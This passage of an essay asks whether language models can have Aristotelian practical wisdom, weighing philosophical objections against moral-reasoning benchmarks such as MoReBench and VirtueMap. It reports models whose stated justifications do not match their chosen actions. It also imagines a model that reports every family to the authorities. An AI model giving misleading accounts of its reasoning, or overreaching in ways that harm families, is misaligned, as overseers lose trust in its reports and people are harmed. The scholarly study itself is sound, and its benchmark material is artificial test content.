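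McDowell's argument therefore depends on what "rules" means in its fourth step. If the word covers every finite program, the conclusion would cast doubt on practical judgement in brains as well as computers, unless brains do something that no computer can simulate. If it covers only principles that people could state and apply, the conclusion is much more plausible, and it does not rule out a machine that learns from examples. On that reading, the argument counts against hand-written rules, and perhaps against expecting too much of a constitution, but not against training.

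Training a network raises the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil in practice, though. Suppose every honest answer in the adviser's training data is also gentle. The network may have learned to be honest, to be gentle or to do some mixture of the two. Nobody will know which until it has to handle a truth that can't be told gently, just as the pupil's mistake showed only when he passed 1000. McDowell would expect a machine that doesn't share human concerns to go wrong at such points, where the examples run out, and experiments can check that prediction.

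### The nice teenager

Some philosophers think no experiment is needed to answer this question. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a system trained on a large set of admirable decisions might behave well even in new circumstances. They think this would be a remarkable achievement but would give the machine only good habits. They call this "nice teenager" morality, after Hursthouse's comparison of people who have good habits without practical wisdom to nice adolescents. On their account, practical wisdom is based neither on rules nor on generalising from cases.

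Groff and Symons's main argument is about conflicts between values. A hospital's system might learn respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. When the two conflict over a scarce treatment, the system needs some way to decide which comes first. A third set of examples could teach it that, but what it learned from them might conflict with something else and need ranking too. Groff and Symons argue that a wise adult doesn't have this trouble. They imagine someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to see a band he has wanted to hear all his life. They think at least some adults would forgive him for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect the machine to be equally stuck. They add that such a system would be conformist, because training pulls its answers towards whatever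 is normal in the data.

The regress is a real problem for a system that learns each principle separately. They discuss Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that, by their count, learned to follow 19 rules and had no way to settle conflicts between them. But a network can also learn from whole cases in which people had to choose between respect and fairness. Like a nurse, it then needs no separate module for ranking principles. The worry about conformism is harder to dismiss, since a system that has learned to predict the usual judgement will do worst where that judgement is mistaken.

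Groff and Symons also argue that practical wisdom is *by definition* a power that can't be reduced to regular sequences of input and response. No test result could then refute their conclusion, but the conclusion also matters less in practice. They say that, as a regularity in behaviour, practical wisdom amounts only to reliably identifying the right course of action. A machine that did this would still lack wisdom in their sense, but it would be good enough for most purposes in a hospital. Wise people also started from a limited number of cases, so Groff and Symons must say that experience develops a power that people have and machines don't. This is close to what Aristotle said about stones, but whether it is true of machines is the point in dispute.

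### Acting for reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons. They argued that even if a machine's moral verdicts were always correct, it wouldn't act *for* the reasons that made them correct, because acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to take something as counting in favour of an act. They compare the machine to a soldier who enlists in a just war because it lets him kill members of an ethnic group he hates. Even if he shoots only legitimate targets, something is badly wrong with what he does. On their view, a machine also lacks good reasons for what it does, even though it feels no hatred.

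*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Stenseke objects to this kind of debate because capacities such as free will and consciousness are so obscure in computational terms that arguing about them doesn't help anyone design a system. He asks instead which moral problems a computer could solve in a reasonable time. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible because the computation most of these problems require grows too fast, as in the salad example. People also have limited time and memory, so this is a stronger argument against perfect machines than against machines that match a wise nurse.

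Stenseke is right that a designer can't do much with the concept of free will. But the question about reasons is easier to study than he allows, because part of it is about what causes a system's answers, which researchers can investigate. If the adviser chooses gentle words because it has registered that the daughter is grieving, and would otherwise have chosen differently, her grief plays at least some of the role in the machine that a reason plays in a person.

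The findings so far are discouraging. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models using a scale of moral development, and found that nearly all the explanations belonged to the most mature stages, whatever the model's size or the prompt. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", but acknowledges that its evidence about the cause is only correlational. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The components the models needed for a moral verdict were the same ones they used for other judgements of good and bad. Many of the seemingly moral features mostly detected a moral word at the end of the prompt, and responded much less to the content of the case. These are small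 models, and using the same components for different kinds of judgement isn't a fault in itself. But a system that responds mainly to the word "morally" isn't responding to the details of the case, as practical judgement requires.

### Picking out what matters

Tests can show whether a model picks out the right features of a situation, whatever goes on inside it. Most early tests only compared the model's verdict with people's. Such tests can't rule out that the model is imitating the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following work by Haas and colleagues, calls the facsimile problem. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly studied which values models have, not whether models can work out what those values require in practice, a task Aristotle assigned to practical wisdom.

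*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into five parts: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion and saying what further information would help. Six models and some members of the public did this for 12 published cases, and almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. A second experiment used 12 new cases with fewer morally loaded words and plenty of distracting detail. In one case, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home. The text mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, alongside the weather, a passing train and his height.

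The table shows how often each model's answer would beat the public's at picking out the relevant features, calculated from the paper's coefficients. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with distracting detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
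| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

On the published cases, none of the six models did worse than the public on any of the five parts. On the new cases, three models did worse than the public at picking out features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them, but all six did about as well as the public at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. McDowell would predict this pattern, in which the difficulty lies in seeing what matters in a case rather than in reasoning about it afterwards.

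The evidence is weaker than the reversal suggests. The second set of cases differed from the first in several ways. They were new as well as cluttered, so some of the earlier success may have come from cases in the models' training data. The human answers were also the best of several for each case, while each model's answer was its first. The researchers added answers from nine professional philosophers to the second experiment, and these did no better than the public's. Either philosophical training doesn't improve this kind of perception, which would fit Aristotle's view, or the judges couldn't recognise the improvement.

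Distraction can also change what models choose. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. Some stories were pleasant, such as one about a picnic, and others were unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. The unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the decent action, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The most extreme result came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that had to answer immediately with a single letter. Its average drop in clear cases was over 30 per cent. The effects on GPT-4.1 were less consistent. People have the same weakness, if we can trust the experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made them more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

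Practical judgement requires responding to relevant changes as well as ignoring irrelevant ones, since Dancy's holism implies that a small difference in context should sometimes change the verdict completely. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular wordings but keep the same verdict in cases where people change theirs.

### Results on newer models

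Models have improved since. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave 1,000 short cases to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first from the case alone and then with noise added (an irrelevant story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation). A program measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. Similarity between the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

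The method avoids having to decide which features are the right ones but, as Kilov and colleagues point out, it also means that a model could score well by producing the same bland list every time. A model could also miss one crucial feature with little effect on its average. If nine features out of ten match at 0.85 and the closest match for the tenth is 0.6, the score is still 0.825. The cases were also easier than those of 2025 in one important way. The researchers used a dictionary of morally charged words to select the clearest examples of each kind of moral concern, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such words. So distractions rarely stop the newer models from identifying a moral issue that the text makes obvious, but it is less certain that they would pick out the thin children as readily.

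### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models use the features once they have them. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (essential). Another language model checked which criteria each answer met. The main results are based on the "thinking trace", the working that a model writes before its final answer. For models whose makers keep the trace private, the results are based on a summary of it.

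On a benchmark of moral dilemmas, fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met on average 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying the relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those about weighing them against each other. Bigger models didn't reliably do better. On a separate set of 150 cases, where the models had to reason within a given theory, they averaged 58 per cent for Aristotle's virtue ethics and about 65 per cent for utilitarian and Kantian reasoning. Individual models differed widely on virtue ethics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 28 per cent and Qwen3-235B 75 per cent. A middling score doesn't prove poor judgement, however, because experts averaged only 0.53 out of 1 on the benchmark's weighted score when they wrote what they considered high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas.

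Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark is unfair to the models. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should mention, but the models had to write an analysis, and no analysis mentions everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists instead, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' points and GPT-5.4 covered 88 per cent. They also found that 44 per cent of the human lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

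This is a good defence of the models' knowledge, but as a defence of their judgement it would also apply to Mistral 7B, a small and old model that covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points while its own analyses scored 54. If such a model can list the considerations almost as well as GPT-5.4, listing them isn't the hard part. Aristotle's young mathematician could probably list them very well too. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer.

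### Ranking answers that somebody else has thought of

The test closest to virtue ethics is VirtueMap, which Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) describe in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*. It presents seven everyday dilemmas, each with five possible responses. In one, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet that managers have already praised, and asks you to keep quiet about it. The responses run from reporting the mistake at once to leaving it alone. For each dilemma, the model ranks the five responses from most to least ethical. The researchers had also ranked the responses by how well each expresses practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance, and kept a ranking only if at least 95 per cent of more than 100 people confirmed it.

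A model's score for a virtue measures how closely its ranking of responses matches the one for that virtue. Both rankings give 5 points to the top response, 4 to the second and so on down to 1. Multiplying each response's two numbers and adding the products gives a total between 35, for opposite rankings, and 55, for identical ones. The score rescales this total to run from 0 to 100, so random rankings would average 50. Across nine model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, the averages were 90 for practical wisdom, 82 for truthfulness, 81 for justice, 78 for courage and 77 for temperance. Claude scored highest for truthfulness and courage, and GPT for temperance. The models gave much the same rankings when asked again.

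A score of 90 for practical wisdom means that the models agree with most people about which responses look sensible. People saw the proposed ranking before confirming it, which makes agreement more likely, as Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge. The formula also gives no extra weight to the top choice, which matters most in practice. A model loses 5 points whether it swaps the best two responses or the worst two, although only the first mistake would lead it to do the wrong thing. Practical wisdom is also ranked separately here as one of five virtues, whereas for Aristotle a person needs it to judge how much truthfulness or courage a situation calls for. The researchers don't claim that the models have virtues, only that their rankings form a profile.

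A more basic limit is that the test supplies the responses, so most of the practical judgement happens before the model starts ranking them. Someone else has already noticed the mistake in the spreadsheet, realised that the colleague's request is a moral matter and thought of five things to do about it. A wise person might have thought of a sixth, such as offering to go with the colleague to report the mistake together.

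The other tests leave more of that work to the model, but none leaves all of it. *Discerning What Matters* buries the relevant details and lets the model propose its own action. But its instructions say that the story has "moral aspects" and ask for up to five "morally relevant features", and the 2026 successor also asks for morally relevant features. Such instructions are a hint that there is probably a moral problem to find. The volunteer at the cat rescue gets no such hint when he visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat, and he has to shift his attention away from that question himself.

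A little evidence suggests that models register moral matters unprompted. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found that its models held information about the moral standard even when nothing had asked for it, although removing that information lowered their moral verdicts only slightly. A model could hold such information without raising the matter with anyone. A direct test would be to give the model the volunteer's notes, ask it only to fill in the adoption form, and check whether it mentions the children. The test would also need to include homes where the children are scruffy but well fed. Otherwise, a model that reported every family to the authorities would pass, even though it would do harm in real use.
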